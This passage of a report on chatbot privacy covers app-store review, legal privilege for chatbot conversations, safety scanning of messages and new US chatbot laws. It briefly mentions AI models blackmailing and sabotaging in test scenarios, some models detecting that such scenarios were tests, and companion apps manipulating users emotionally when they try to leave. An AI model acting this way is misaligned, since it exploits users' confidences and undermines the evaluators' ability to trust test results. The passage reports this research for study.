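An app store could refuse chatbots that ask for personal information they don't need. A reviewer could have simulated users talk to each new chatbot and count its questions, which would probably catch one as blunt as the direct chatbot in the London experiment. The reciprocal chatbot would be harder to distinguish from an honest companion. No published trial shows how well such a review would work. An operator could also pass the review and then change the system prompt, or avoid the store by running a freely available model on a private website.

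Apple took a smaller step in November 2025, when it changed its rules to require apps to get users' permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Users of a "wrapper" app could learn from this where their words are going, but the rule doesn't make the app's own database more secure.

Another proposal is to give conversations with chatbots the legal protection that conversations with a therapist have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for something like this in 2025. Such a privilege could keep a woman's conversations about her marriage out of her divorce case. Depending on how lawmakers wrote it, it could also help OpenAI resist demands for its logs in copyright cases, so the company has its own reasons to want it. A privilege limits what courts and opposing lawyers can obtain. It would not prevent theft. It also would not stop the provider from using conversations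 for advertising unless it came with a duty of confidentiality like a therapist's.

### Training models not to exploit confidences

Training can change what a model does with private facts, at least in tests. Anthropic's extra training sharply reduced misbehaviour in its blackmail and sabotage scenarios, but some later models detected that such scenarios were tests, so the improvement in real use could be smaller.

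Developers also need to test for less dramatic ways of exploiting people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. Some made users feel guilty for leaving, and the manipulation kept people talking. *CoMPASS* tests whether models encourage dependence over a long conversation in which the user withdraws from other people and comes to treat the chatbot as one of their most important relationships. Its scenarios are deliberately extreme so that almost everyone can agree a chatbot should not encourage the dependence they show, which means a model could pass and still make a mildly lonely person a little more dependent.

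Neither kind of test measures whether a model exploits something the user told it weeks earlier. Researchers could adapt Kwok and colleagues' method to test this. They could give the model two histories, only one of which includes a fear of abandonment, and then have the user try to cancel a subscription.

Training protects people only from the model that receives it. It cannot stop a thief from reading the conversations, and a dishonest operator can choose a model without the training or remove the training from a model whose weights are public.

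### When safety requires someone to look

Providers scan conversations for signs of suicide, violence and fraud, which they cannot do if no person or software can read the messages. The American Medical Association has asked Congress for both strict limits on data retention and ongoing safety monitoring, according to Kwesi and colleagues. These demands are partly compatible, since software can check a message and then discard it, but they conflict when someone needs to investigate a past conversation that has been deleted.

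Strict confidentiality can keep a person in danger from getting help. The young woman in NPR's report told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. A system that alerted someone might have brought her help, but if she had known about it, she might not have told ChatGPT anything.

Experiments give conflicting evidence on whether monitoring silences people. Gratch and colleagues' participants feared judgement more when they believed somebody was watching, but in Schick and colleagues' experiment, telling people that researchers would immediately review their answers made no difference. Neither experiment involved the threat that worried one of Kwesi's participants, who said that being too honest "could lead to the police showing up at your house".

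OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers could read conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that it might alert the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a billion people use a chatbot each week, a system that wrongly flags one in 2,000 of them will flag 500,000 people a week in error. Sending all those conversations to reviewers would itself be a large breach of privacy.

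A chatbot can avoid much of this by responding to a crisis within the conversation, for example by offering a helpline number. No person has to read the exchange, and the software can run on the user's device or in sealed hardware. But this does little for someone who ignores the number, and it doesn't help a provider find a fraudster who runs hundreds of accounts, because detecting the pattern requires comparing the accounts' records. If an assistant is compromised, a criminal could also use the system that identifies suicidal users for counsellors to find vulnerable people.

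### Laws passed and proposed in 2025 and 2026

New American laws deal more with crises than with privacy. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot is not human if users might otherwise think it was. New York introduced similar requirements in November 2025. Illinois and Nevada banned AI from providing mental health treatment. Kwesi and colleagues point out that state laws mostly cover services that claim to offer mental health care and the professionals who use them, and largely leave out people who use a general chatbot for the same purpose.

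The procedures for suicidal users require software to read messages, but companies don't necessarily have to keep those messages. California will also require operators to report how often they refer people to crisis services, without including users' personal information. None of these four states' laws makes chatbot conversations as confidential as therapy.

The Trump administration's AI policy framework of March 2026 relies on parents to manage children's account settings and proposes overriding state AI laws. California's governor responded ten days later with an order that emphasised companies' own safeguards. Kwesi and colleagues favour California's approach, because many of their participants did not understand the controls they would have to manage. Those participants were adults judging controls for themselves, so this is only indirect evidence of how well parents would manage their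 children's settings.

In October 2025, US senators proposed the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors and make companies verify users' ages. Age checks could keep children away from manipulative companions, but many methods require adults to show an identity document or their face. Those methods would make it harder to use a chatbot anonymously, which could discourage people from confiding in it, given what Croes and colleagues found about anonymity.
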